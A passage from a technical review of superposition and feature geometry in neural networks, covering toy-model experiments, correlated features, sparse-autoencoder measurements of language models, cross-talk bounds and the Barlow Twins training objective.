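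These results agree with classical efficient coding. When features are independent and have equal variance, the covariance matrix of the units is proportional to WWᵀ, so the units are white (uncorrelated, with equal variance) only if WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. For n directions of length 1 in m units, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs, and a layer reaches it only under the same condition. A whitened layer of such features therefore has directions that overlap as little as possible, and every shape in the table has this property within its own subspace. With 400 features in 30 units, the bound corresponds to a typical cosine magnitude of about 0.18, or angles about 10 degrees from perpendicular.

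Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model, and a comment published with their paper shows how easily the geometry changes. In it, Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the case of two independent features and one unit exactly, leaving out the bias. When both features are important and often present, the best directions are nearly identical. This happens because features that are never negative have positive averages, and without a bias the network has to reproduce those averages through W, so the features act as if they were correlated.

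### Sharing out the units

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much room each feature gets. They define the *capacity* of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and falls as others overlap it. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of units. In a triangle each of the three features gets 2/3 of a unit, and in a pentagon each of the five gets 2/5.

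They then treat capacity as a budget, like the power budget of the noisy linear codes. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the error equally for every feature that has part of a unit. A feature gets a whole unit if more capacity would reduce the error by more than this even then, and none if even its first share would reduce the error by less. That explains why many features in these networks had either a whole unit of capacity or none.

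To get exact answers, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σvᵢfᵢ², from independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The weight vᵢ is the feature's importance. The expected error is

(k − 1) Σ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where k is the features' *kurtosis*, here the average of their fourth power. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and higher for one that is usually near zero but occasionally large. Features share units only if k is above 3. The most important feature that shares can then have up to (k − 1)/2 times the importance of the least important one. If each feature is present 10 per cent of the time and has Gaussian values when present, k is 30 and the ratio is 14.5, so sharing is common. At k = 5 the ratio is only 2.

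The second term of the error contains squared inner products, so a cosine of 0.3 adds exactly as much error as a cosine of −0.3. When room is limited, independent features in this task therefore produce less error if they are close to perpendicular, whether the angles between them are acute or obtuse. The earlier networks tended toward negative cosines because of their ReLU. The shared features also formed one large group here, whereas those in the earlier networks often formed many small ones.

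### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also tested *correlated sets*, whose features are always present or absent together although their values vary independently, and *anticorrelated sets*, in which only one feature can be present at a time. The network gave correlated features perpendicular directions when it had enough room, placed them close together when it had less, and stored only their principal component when it had less still. Anticorrelated features tended to point in opposite directions.

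Correlated features could be perpendicular even in a layer with fewer units than features. When a layer of three units represented two sets of three correlated features, training often arranged the six features as an octahedron. The three members of each set were perpendicular to one another, and each lay opposite a member of the other set.

Another experiment put six features, in three correlated pairs, into two units. Very sparse features formed a hexagon with partners 60 degrees apart. As the features became denser, the angle between partners shrank to zero. The strength of the correlation can't explain this, because the correlation between partners fell as the features became denser, from about 0.73 when they were present 10 per cent of the time to 0.23 when they were present 90 per cent of the time.

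The linear theory gives partners identical directions at every density, because two units are too few to represent even the three sums. The trained network did the same when features were dense, but it gave partners different directions once features were sparse enough for a ReLU to separate them.

Correlations also affect which features end up close together. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment that trained ten networks on each kind of data, from different random starting points, and compared the cosines between the same pairs of features in different networks. With 30 features in ten dimensions, the correlation between two networks' cosines averaged 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.26 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.88 for inputs correlated across the whole set. Independent features are interchangeable, so chance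 largely decides which ones end up close together, but it plays a much smaller role when correlations run throughout the data.

### Interference that helps

Small sets of correlated features are a poor model of text, in which thousands of words are correlated to different degrees. Prieto and colleagues argue that with realistic correlations a network can use interference instead of only suppressing it.

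If two features, f₁ and f₂, always have the same value and one unit stores both with weight 1/√2, the signal for f₁ is ‖w₁‖²f₁ = f₁/2. The interference from f₂ is f₂/2, which also equals f₁/2, so interference supplies half of the correct output, f₁.

The best linear network does the same on a larger scale. Its matrix WᵀW projects the features onto the first m principal components of the data. Once the bias has taken care of the averages, the interference on feature i is

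(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ − εᵢ

where εᵢ is the remaining error. If the data vary along only m components, εᵢ is zero and the interference supplies exactly what the signal lacks. Prieto and colleagues call it *linear superposition* when features overlap but a linear decoder can still recover them accurately.

Projection also needs much smaller weights. If a ReLU has to remove the interference, each direction needs a squared length of about 1 to preserve its signal, so storing n features takes a total squared norm of about n. A projection onto m components has a total squared norm of exactly m, because m of its eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. For 10,000 features in 200 units, the total is about 10,000 with the ReLU and 200 with projection.

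Having more features than dimensions doesn't by itself force features into clusters. A 200-dimensional layer can hold 10,000 directions with a typical pairwise cosine of only 0.07 in absolute value. Strong clustering in such a layer needs another explanation, and correlation between features is one.

### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues tested the two strategies on twelve binary features that stand for the months. Each sample starts from a month's position on a circle, with a little random noise added, and includes each month with a probability that falls with its distance from that point. With the default settings, a sample centred on January includes January 95 per cent of the time, February 91 per cent, April 12 per cent and July about 0.1 per cent. They trained networks of different widths on these data, with and without a ReLU.

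With fewer than six units, both kinds of network reproduced the circle. In the two-unit linear solution, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart and each month's squared length is only 1/6, so most of its reconstruction comes from other months. The two-feature calculation suggests this should happen when a network has few units for its features.

With six to ten units, the networks with a ReLU arranged the features in opposite pairs instead of a circle. Six units have room for exactly six such pairs, one on each axis. If January shares an axis with July, the two rarely cancel, because they rarely occur together. January and February are then perpendicular, although they are as strongly correlated as before.

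The linear networks, trained on the same data at the same widths, represented only the principal components. Arranging features in opposite pairs therefore depends on the ReLU, and it helps only because the paired features are so rarely active together. A theory based on covariances and linear decoding does not predict this arrangement. Results were similar for data arranged on a figure of eight or a sphere, where the two kinds of network matched at two and three units but differed in wider layers.

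With twelve units, every feature had its own direction perpendicular to the others, and the circle had disappeared from the weights. When there is ample power, the noisy linear codes with the smallest error would spread correlated features more than 90 degrees apart. These networks have no noise, and their tied weights can reconstruct everything only if WᵀW is close to the identity, so their features spread no further than 90 degrees apart.

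#### What full capacity implies

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the features' capacities add up to the number of units, the features must fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. Within each group's subspace, WWᵀ stretches every direction by the same factor. The theorem covers all the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found.

Using all the available capacity doesn't determine whether features cluster or spread out. If the twelve months are features arranged on a circle in two units, each has a capacity of 1/6, for a total of 2. If they are arranged as six opposite pairs in six units, each has a capacity of 1/2, for a total of 6. Both arrangements use all the capacity, but neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87 in the first and 0 in the second.

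The theorem does exclude some clusters. For example, two features 60 degrees apart in a layer of two units have a capacity of 0.8 each, which leaves 0.4 of the total of 2 unused. But a code can leave some of this capacity unused and still be efficient. With clean inputs, a fixed power budget and a correlation of 0.6 between the two features, the code that transmits the most information has a cosine of −0.6 between their directions, and its capacities add up to only 1.47.

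To check how often trained networks satisfy the condition, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with 16 to 512 units on 1,024 independent features. The totals were close to the maximum, with slightly larger gaps when features were very sparse. They tested only toy models, and none of the runs included correlated features. It is therefore reasonable to expect the theorem's clean groups when features are independent, but these results don't justify assuming them for text.

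### Ten thousand words

To study known features with realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature is the presence of one of the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for every word that appears in them and a 0 for every word that doesn't. The dataset has 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation. The network is the same as before, with tied weights and a ReLU.

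With 200 units, the word directions formed clear clusters, such as verbs, personal names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 units, which fits the prediction that related features separate as a layer widens. However, the evidence is mostly maps made with UMAP, which draws vectors in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters. Such maps show which words are neighbours but not how large their cosines are, and every word has a nearest neighbour even if all the angles are close to 90 degrees.

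#### Months and Roman numerals

The months provide a more precise test. In the Wikipedia data, January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the month features form a circle when plotted on their first two principal components. The month directions in a network with 1,000 units also formed a circle. No two of them were perpendicular, but a linear decoder still recovered the months, explaining 98 per cent of their variance (R² = 0.98).

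The fact that a linear decoder can recover the months well doesn't show that the interference was useful, because it could also do so if the months had perpendicular directions. The match between the circle in the data and the circle in the weights is better evidence that correlations shaped the geometry.

The layer width at which features switch from clustered to perpendicular differs between groups of words. Prieto and colleagues added up the squared inner products between the vectors for the months, and did the same for the first ten Roman numerals. In narrow layers, both groups had an ordered structure. As the layers widened, the months became nearly perpendicular while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in order. The capacity account would predict this, because errors on a frequent word affect more samples, so the word should get its own dimension at a smaller width.

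#### "Beatles" and its context

To show that interference helps, Prieto and colleagues compared how well the network reconstructed a word on its own and in real samples. If all interference were harmful, the network would reconstruct isolated words best. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² was near zero in isolation but above 0.5 in real samples. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained it.

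The ReLU and the bias are still needed, because related words can appear without the band's name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word contributes 0.7, its usual context contributes 0.8, and the bias subtracts 0.6. The output is 0.9 when both are present, 0.2 for the context alone and 0.1 for the word alone. The network mostly avoids false alarms, but it barely detects the word in an unusual setting.

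"Christmas" is a milder case. When it appears alone, the network outputs 0.2 for it instead of the correct 1, and words such as "December" raise that output. The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that lists them all doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

The purely linear theory of superposition describes a small minority of the words in a network with 800 units. With an R² threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder, and the remaining 5,405 presumably missed the threshold with both. But interference wasn't necessarily harmful for the 4,073 words that needed a ReLU, since the "Beatles" example combines helpful context with non-linear filtering.

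Words that the network stored badly also clustered by meaning, as Prieto and colleagues found when they kept only words with an R² below 0.3. In the network with 200 units, the science words separated into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network could reconstruct many of them only partially. A layer can learn which words a rare word tends to appear with, and place it among them, even when the layer is much too narrow to represent whether that particular word is present.

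### Why weight decay brings clusters back

When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, the clusters that had faded at 800 units returned, and clusters remained visible over a wider range of layer sizes. This fits the prediction that a penalty on large weights makes related features cluster. The earlier calculation doesn't explain the result, however, because large weights were useful there for raising the signal above the noise in the units, and these networks have no noise.

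The difference in norm between projection and filtering gives one explanation. A penalty on the total squared norm can favor a solution with a norm of 800 over one with a norm of 10,000, even if the smaller solution reconstructs individual words less accurately.

The two-feature case shows that weight decay can cluster features even without a bottleneck or a ReLU. Take features with correlation r, two units and tied linear weights. Let g₊ and g₋ be the squared gains on the sum and the difference, and let μ be the strength of the penalty. Training then minimises

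(1 + r)(1 − g₊)² + (1 − r)(1 − g₋)² + μ(g₊ + g₋)

and the best gains are

g₊ = 1 − μ/(2(1 + r)) and g₋ = 1 − μ/(2(1 − r))

or zero where the formula gives a negative number. The penalty shrinks the difference more than the sum, because the difference varies less and contributes less to the error. At r = 0.6 the directions are perpendicular without weight decay, 74 degrees apart at μ = 0.4 and identical at μ = 0.8. (At μ = 3.2 and above, both gains are zero.)

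This result doesn't depend on tied weights. If the decoder has its own weights and the penalty applies equally to both sets, the best linear solution has the same angles, up to a rescaling of μ. Weight decay is therefore a reason to expect features to cluster in networks with plenty of room, where interference alone would let them separate.

### Directions that a computation needs

Some feature geometry does not depend on which inputs occur together. Prieto and colleagues distinguish *presence-coding* features, such as "this word is January", from *value-coding* features, which are numbers that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. They trained two networks on tasks that require value-coding features.

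The first network received two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and had to output which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. The second added two whole numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. No pair of inputs appeared more than once, so no two cities or numbers were especially likely to occur together. If the theory considers only how often inputs occur together, it gives no reason to expect a smaller angle for one pair than for another.

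The networks nevertheless learned highly structured vectors for their inputs. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Coordinates are useful here because subtracting one city's from another's gives the compass direction between them. Seattle and Portland therefore get similar values along the vector directions that encode coordinates, even though the training data don't pair them more often than Seattle and Miami.

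In the addition network, the numbers formed circles. Sines and cosines are useful for this task because of identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Numbers that are close together on such a circle need not be close in value. If the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle five times, 0 and 1 are about 16 degrees apart, but 0 and 23 are only about 6 degrees apart.

To check that the networks used these values, Prieto and colleagues removed parts of the input vectors. They first kept only the value-coding directions, which meant replacing more than 90 per cent of the dimensions with their averages. Then they did the reverse and removed only the value-coding directions. The accuracies were:

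| Task | Full network | Only value directions kept | Value directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass direction | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Most of the information needed for the tasks was therefore in a few value-coding directions. This is stronger evidence than a picture of a circle or a map because it shows that the network's answers depend on the structure.

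These results limit what the correlations between inputs can predict, but they don't contradict the linear account of features. If latitude and longitude count as the features, each has one direction, and the map is a plot of their values. Counting each city as a feature instead gives the same layer 1,000 features, with a pattern of angles that is hard to explain. A prediction about a layer's feature geometry therefore depends on what one counts as a feature.

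Prieto and colleagues propose comparing the geometry with how often the inputs occur together. A match suggests that correlations shaped the superposition, while value coding is more likely if there is structure without such correlations. The test works well for these two tasks because the experimenters removed the correlations, but it is less decisive when both explanations predict the same shape. For example, a network might arrange months in a circle because the statistics of text have that shape, or because it uses the circle to calculate dates.

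### Tied weights and a single task

Experiments with tied weights overstate how much error interference must cause. Shi and colleagues compare tied and separate linear readouts for independent features whose directions have equal length and overlap as little as possible. With n features in m units, the tied readout's error is n/m times that of the best separate readout, or 50 times for 10,000 features in 200 units. A ReLU can remove some of this error with either readout. But separate readouts can also cancel part of the interference, so the need to reduce overlap constrains the angles between features less than these experiments suggest. Prieto and colleagues leave separate weights to future work.

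Most of the experiments also train the network only on reconstruction. Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, but its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is still a form of recall. It too had tied weights and weight decay. None of the correlated-feature experiments required a network to respond in opposite ways to two features that usually occur together, so they can't show whether such features would separate when later layers have to distinguish them.

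## Feature directions measured in large trained models

Nobody chose the features of a large language model, so measuring the angles between them means estimating their directions first. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the activity of one layer. It learns a long list of directions, its *dictionary*, and rewrites each activity vector h as a sum of a few of them:

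h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction belongs to a *latent*, a unit of the autoencoder. The autoencoder computes the coefficient aᵢ by taking the inner product of h with another vector, eᵢ, and setting the result to zero if it is small. Training rewards a sum that closely matches h and has few non-zero coefficients. Researchers work out what a latent represents by reading the texts that activate it.

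A latent therefore has two directions, which can differ substantially. The vector dᵢ is what the latent adds to the activity, so it estimates a feature direction. The vector eᵢ is a readout direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that the need for sparse activity shapes the readout directions more than meaning does, and recommends comparing latents by the cosines between their dᵢ. All the dictionary cosines below are between dᵢ vectors.

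The experimenter chooses how many latents the dictionary has and how many can be active at once, and both choices affect the resulting directions. Good scores don't guarantee that those directions belong to the model. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Clusters, circles and lobes

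Bricken and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), found that latents with related meanings had neighbouring directions. Templeton and colleagues (2024) scaled the method up to a commercial model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and found the same pattern. For example, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lay near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Prieto and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that real features aren't arranged simply to keep their inner products small.

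Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Interventions on the circles in two models showed that the models use them for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) looked for structure at three scales. At the smallest scale, some groups of four latents formed parallelograms or trapezoids, as in the well-known case where the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". Removing irrelevant directions, such as those for word length, made these shapes clearer. At the middle scale, latents for mathematics and code clustered in a "lobe". At the largest scale, the variances of the whole cloud of directions followed a power law, which was steepest in the middle layers. Evenly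 spread directions would have equal variances. The paper does not explain why this structure forms.

Maps of clusters can exaggerate how close together related latents are. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) collected latents that respond to informal language in several languages. At one layer, their average cosine was 0.065, compared with 0.0007 among random latents. The difference is real, but a cosine of 0.065 corresponds to an angle of 86 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular.

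In a large group of directions with an average pairwise cosine of 0.065, the average cosine between a direction and the group's mean direction is about 0.25. A later layer that reads along the mean direction would therefore pick up a little of every latent in the group, even though few pairs of latents interfere much with each other.

### Overlap averaged over a whole vocabulary

One way to avoid the dictionary is to use vectors that the model itself stores. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the readout directions at the end of language models, which are the vectors used to score each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared cosine between two of these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width of the model.

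In Liu and colleagues' small networks, error also fell as 1/m when the networks represented all their features with overlap, almost regardless of how common each feature was. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as about m^(−0.91). They conclude that superposition is an important reason why wider models perform better.

The 1/m pattern is weak evidence about feature geometry, however, because random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m. An average over all pairs can also hide clusters. In a model of width 1,000 with 50,000 tokens, for example, every token could have ten close relatives with a cosine of 0.5, and this would raise the average squared cosine of about 0.001 by only 0.00005, or 5 per cent.

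### Does co-occurrence predict the angles?

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give the most precise account of how text statistics produce these shapes. They start from word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. If y is how often two words co-occur, divided by how often they would by chance, then a wide enough model gives their vectors an inner product of approximately

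2(y − 1)/(y + 1)

Two words that co-occur three times as often as chance have vectors with an inner product of 1. The inner product is 0 at the chance rate and −0.67 at half the chance rate.

The circle of months follows from a symmetry. If how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, each principal component of their vectors is a wave around the year. The two slowest waves, a sine and a cosine, trace the circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples. Years of history don't wrap around, so the same argument gives a rippled curve with two ends. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives the sphere on which language models place celestial objects.

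Karkada and colleagues' predicted curves closely matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activity of a language model. When they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, the months kept their geometry in embeddings of moderate width. This is probably because months appear alongside many of the same seasonal words, so "January" and "February" get similar vectors even if they never appear in the same sentence.

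That result complicates the simple version of the correlation account. The features "this word is January" and "this word is February" exclude each other, because a single word can't be both months, so the two-feature theory predicts that their directions should be pushed apart, if anything. But if the features are "this passage is about January" and "this passage is about February", they are positively correlated. Whether correlations predict a cluster therefore depends on the length of text over which they are measured, and nobody knows the right length for a layer in the middle of a language model.

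*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compared vectors for 171 emotions in Google's Gemma. For each of the 14,535 pairs, it measured the cosine between the two vectors and how similar their activity was across words of ordinary text. The correlation between these two measures was 0.907.

Some of the agreement behind this figure is built into the measurement, because a vector's activity here is the projection of the layer's activity onto it. If the layer's activity varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two projections would equal the cosine between the vectors, whatever the text was about. Some emotions had similar directions but tended to occur one at a time, and these exceptions are more informative. A stricter test would have people or a separate model label the emotions in each passage, and compare those labels with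 the cosines.

### Three ways to get a cluster

A cluster of latents can come from correlated data, from a computation that requires the structure, or from the dictionary, which is the easiest source to overlook. Bricken and colleagues described *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Suppose a model has a single direction for "a month". A large dictionary may have one latent for months in dates and another for months in novels, both pointing in nearly the original direction. These latents would look like a tight cluster of related features, even though the model has only one feature.

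A second artefact, *absorption*, can make perpendicular features look closer together than they are. Suppose "mentions a month" and "mentions December" have perpendicular directions of equal length in the model. Every text that mentions December also mentions a month, so the autoencoder would normally need two active latents to reconstruct both features. It can use only one if its December latent points along the sum of both directions and its month latent stays inactive on those texts. The reconstruction is just as good, but the two latents are now 45 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.71), even though the model's own feature directions are perpendicular.

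Doing without a dictionary doesn't always help. A popular alternative estimates a feature direction by subtracting the average activity without the feature from the average activity with it. If two features have a correlation of r and equal variance, this gives w₁ + rw₂ for the first and w₂ + rw₁ for the second. When the true directions are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the estimates is

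2r/(1 + r²)

At r = 0.6, the measured cosine would be 0.88. The method would therefore give an angle of 28 degrees between features that are 90 degrees apart, and correlation and cosine would appear to match very well.

Different interventions should affect the three kinds of cluster differently:

| Origin of the cluster | What should change it | What should leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated data | Retraining the model on text with different co-occurrence | A new dictionary for the same model |
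| A computation | Retraining on a task that doesn't need the structure | Removing the correlations but keeping the task |
| The dictionary | A different dictionary size or sparsity | Nothing in the model, because the cluster isn't there |

The tests in the first two rows require retraining, which is hardly practical for a large language model. Intervening on a trained model, as Engels and colleagues did with circular features, shows that the model uses a structure but not how the structure arose.

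Cosines alone don't show that a model uses a structure. As *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out, a high cosine shows that two latents write in similar directions, but not that they are active on the same words or that one affects the other. Checking when latents are active can help identify splitting, since latents split from one feature often have similar directions but are rarely active together. This pattern is only a hint, because the model itself might have separate features for alternatives such as January and February.

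Another check is to train several autoencoders from different random starting points. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) does this for four language models and matches latents by their directions, their activity or their effects, allowing one latent to correspond to parts of several others. In larger dictionaries, weakly active latents accounted for a substantial part of the remaining mismatch, so a cluster made of such latents is somewhat suspect. Even a cluster that appears in every autoencoder may not be real, because absorption lets an autoencoder use one fewer active latent whatever its starting point, and so could recur every time.

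### A bound that random directions reach

None of these comparisons measures how evenly a whole set of directions spreads out. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, do this with a lower bound on *cross-talk*. Give each of F directions in d dimensions a linear readout, scaled to return 1 when its own feature is present with value 1. Cross-talk is what the readout returns when a different feature is present instead. If F is larger than d, the mean squared cross-talk over all pairs is at least

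(F − d)/(d(F − 1))

With three directions in two dimensions, the bound is 1/4. Three directions 120 degrees apart reach it, since every pair has a cosine of −0.5. (This is the bound that Shi and colleagues give for equally long directions, averaged over pairs and extended to any linear readout.)

Researchers have taken closeness to the bound as a sign that training found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues show that it is no such sign, by working out exactly what the distance from the bound measures. Each direction has a *leverage* between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of a dimension that it has to itself. It is 1 if no combination of the other directions can reproduce it, and close to 0 if they can do so with small coefficients. The leverages always add up to d. With the best linear readout, the squared cross-talk on a direction with leverage h, summed over all the other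 features, is

1/h − 1

This grows steeply as h shrinks. Taking leverage from a direction that has little therefore adds more cross-talk than giving it to another direction removes. The total is smallest when every direction has the same leverage, d/F, and then it equals the bound. Any excess comes entirely from uneven leverage. (Leverage is the capacity of Scherlis and colleagues with one change: their measure reads each feature along its own direction, while leverage assumes the best linear readout.)

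Suppose two of the three directions in the small example are identical and the third is perpendicular to them. The leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the mean squared cross-talk is 1/3, which is 1.33 times the bound. A large set of random directions is much closer to the bound, because no part of the space is much more crowded than any other, so each direction has almost the same leverage. Directions can therefore be close to the bound without any training.

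A code can also reach the bound when its features are clustered. If it includes each of d perpendicular directions twice, every leverage is 1/2, so the code reaches the bound exactly, even though no readout of any kind could distinguish two features that share a direction.

#### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues calculated the ratio of cross-talk to the bound for 40 released matrices, after scaling all directions to the same length. Of these matrices, 24 come from sparse autoencoders. The other 16 are part of the language model LFM2.5-350M and contain the directions that its hidden units write into the rest of the network. They compared each matrix with a random matrix of the same shape.

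| Matrices | Number | Cross-talk divided by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 7 | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Autoencoders on Qwen models | 11 | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| Autoencoders on Pythia-160m | 3 | 1.0674–1.0749 |
| Autoencoders on SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0105–1.1351 |
| Hidden units of LFM2.5-350M | 16 | 1.0083 and above |
| Autoencoders on a randomly initialised SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0038–1.0065 |

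All 40 matrices from trained models lie above their random counterparts. The bottom row is a control for the effect of fitting an autoencoder. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained autoencoders with the same recipe and data on SmolLM2 and on a copy whose weights were still random. The trained model's dictionary was less even in all ten layers. Fitting an autoencoder therefore explains only a small part of the excess, and the rest depends on what the model learned.

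This control is limited to a single pair of models. The random copy also lacks the organised features that an autoencoder might split or absorb, so it can't show how much of the trained model's unevenness comes from those artefacts. The hidden units of LFM2.5 are also uneven, and measuring them doesn't require a dictionary, which avoids those artefacts, but a hidden unit needn't correspond to one feature.

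The layer affected the ratio more than the size of the dictionary did. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the deepest layer tested. In Pythia-160m, a dictionary 16 times as large raised the ratio only from 1.0674 to 1.0734. Latents that are never active count towards the ratio even though they don't affect the autoencoder's output, so two autoencoders with identical outputs can have different ratios.

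The excess is small in absolute terms. The Qwen3-8B dictionary has 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, so the bound corresponds to a typical cross-talk of 0.0151. A ratio of 1.2018 raises that to 0.0166. The worst directions are affected more than the typical one. Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active together before there is certain to be a feature that no linear readout with a threshold can read correctly. All 40 matrices reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions did. This limit applies to the worst combination of features, which may never occur in text.

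### Uneven directions and good performance

Borobia and colleagues also trained small networks with different training objectives. Each network received sparse inputs, had half as many units as inputs, and had to output each input with negative values replaced by zero. Some networks minimised the squared error (L2) and others the fourth power of the error (L4). One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under L2, but as much as 10,000 of them under L4, so a network trained with L4 can't reach a low loss if it neglects a few features.

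| Units | L2 | L4 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 |

The L4 networks spread leverage almost perfectly evenly, while the L2 networks ended up 18 to 32 times above the bound. With 400 units, a linear readout with a threshold could recover every feature of the L4 networks when up to ten were active, but it could do so for the L2 networks only when one was active. The L2 networks' ratios mostly reflect large differences in the lengths of their directions and reveal little about the angles between them. They aren't comparable with the ratios for the released dictionaries, because Borobia and colleagues had equalised the lengths there.

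A network far from the bound can do its task better than one closer to it. In an experiment with 50 units, the L2 networks had a mean squared error about 30 per cent lower than the L4 networks. This is unsurprising because the L2 networks were trained to reduce squared error, but it means the bound doesn't define the best arrangement for every purpose.

Correlated features give a more basic reason to doubt that even spreading is best. The bound counts every pair of features equally, whether they occur together constantly or never. Return to the three features in two dimensions, and suppose that the first two always have the same value, a, while the third has an unrelated value, b. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, they add up to zero, so the layer's activity is

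a(w₁ + w₂) + bw₃ = (b − a)w₃

The activity of the code that reaches the bound depends only on the difference between a and b, so no decoder can recover the two values. The clustered code is at 1.33 times the bound, but its first two directions are identical and its third is perpendicular to them, so its activity is (2a, b) and a linear decoder recovers all three features exactly.

Feature directions in trained language models could be unevenly arranged because the models use correlations in text to fit more into each layer. The unevenness could also arise because training stopped short of a better arrangement, or because a few directions crowd together without any benefit. The ratio would look the same in each case. Borobia and colleagues didn't compare the ratio with reconstruction quality or with how well the latents work for steering a model. Testing whether the unevenness helps would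 require changing the arrangement during training and measuring what the model gains or loses.

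## Training objectives that spread or cluster representations

Many researchers have added a term to a network's training objective that rearranges its activity, then measured the effect on performance. Few of these terms act on feature directions. A layer's activity can be written as a table with a row for each example (such as an image or a passage of text) and a column for each unit. Penalising correlation between columns decorrelates the units, and pushing the rows apart spreads the examples. Neither operation involves features, so working out how it affects their directions requires a separate argument.

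Spreading units and spreading examples are closely related. The squared entries of ZᵀZ, which compares units, have the same sum as those of ZZᵀ, which compares examples. If every row and column of Z has a fixed length, reducing the total squared overlap between units therefore reduces the total between examples by the same amount.

### Barlow Twins

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, turned Barlow's hypothesis into a way of training image networks without labels. They make two distorted views of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, and pass both through the same network. Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch of images, between unit i's response to one view and unit j's response to the other. Training minimises

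Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is zero when every unit responds the same way to both views. The second sum penalises correlation between different units, with a weight λ of 0.005. In a network with two units, if both track the same property of the image and are unaffected by the distortions, every entry of C is 1 and the loss is 2λ. If they track two uncorrelated properties instead, the loss is zero. If they respond only to the distortions, C is close to zero and the loss is about 2.

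A loss of zero means that the units are white, since the method also rescales each unit to the same variance. For a linear code, whitening would put positively correlated features more than 90 degrees apart. But the loss applies to an extra block of 8,192 units that the researchers discard after training. They keep an earlier layer of 2,048 units, and the loss doesn't determine the angles between features in that layer.

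A linear classifier trained on the kept layer correctly sorted 73.2 per cent of test images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A network trained with labels throughout reached 76.5 per cent, and the best rival method trained without labels reached 75.3 per cent. Barlow Twins did particularly well when labels were scarce. With labels for 1 per cent of the images, it reached 55.0 per cent, compared with 25.4 per cent for a network trained on those labels alone.

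Zbontar and colleagues removed each term in turn in shorter training runs. Accuracy was 71.4 per cent with the full loss and 57.3 per cent with agreement alone. With decorrelation alone it was 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing, so units can be perfectly decorrelated without conveying anything about what an image shows.

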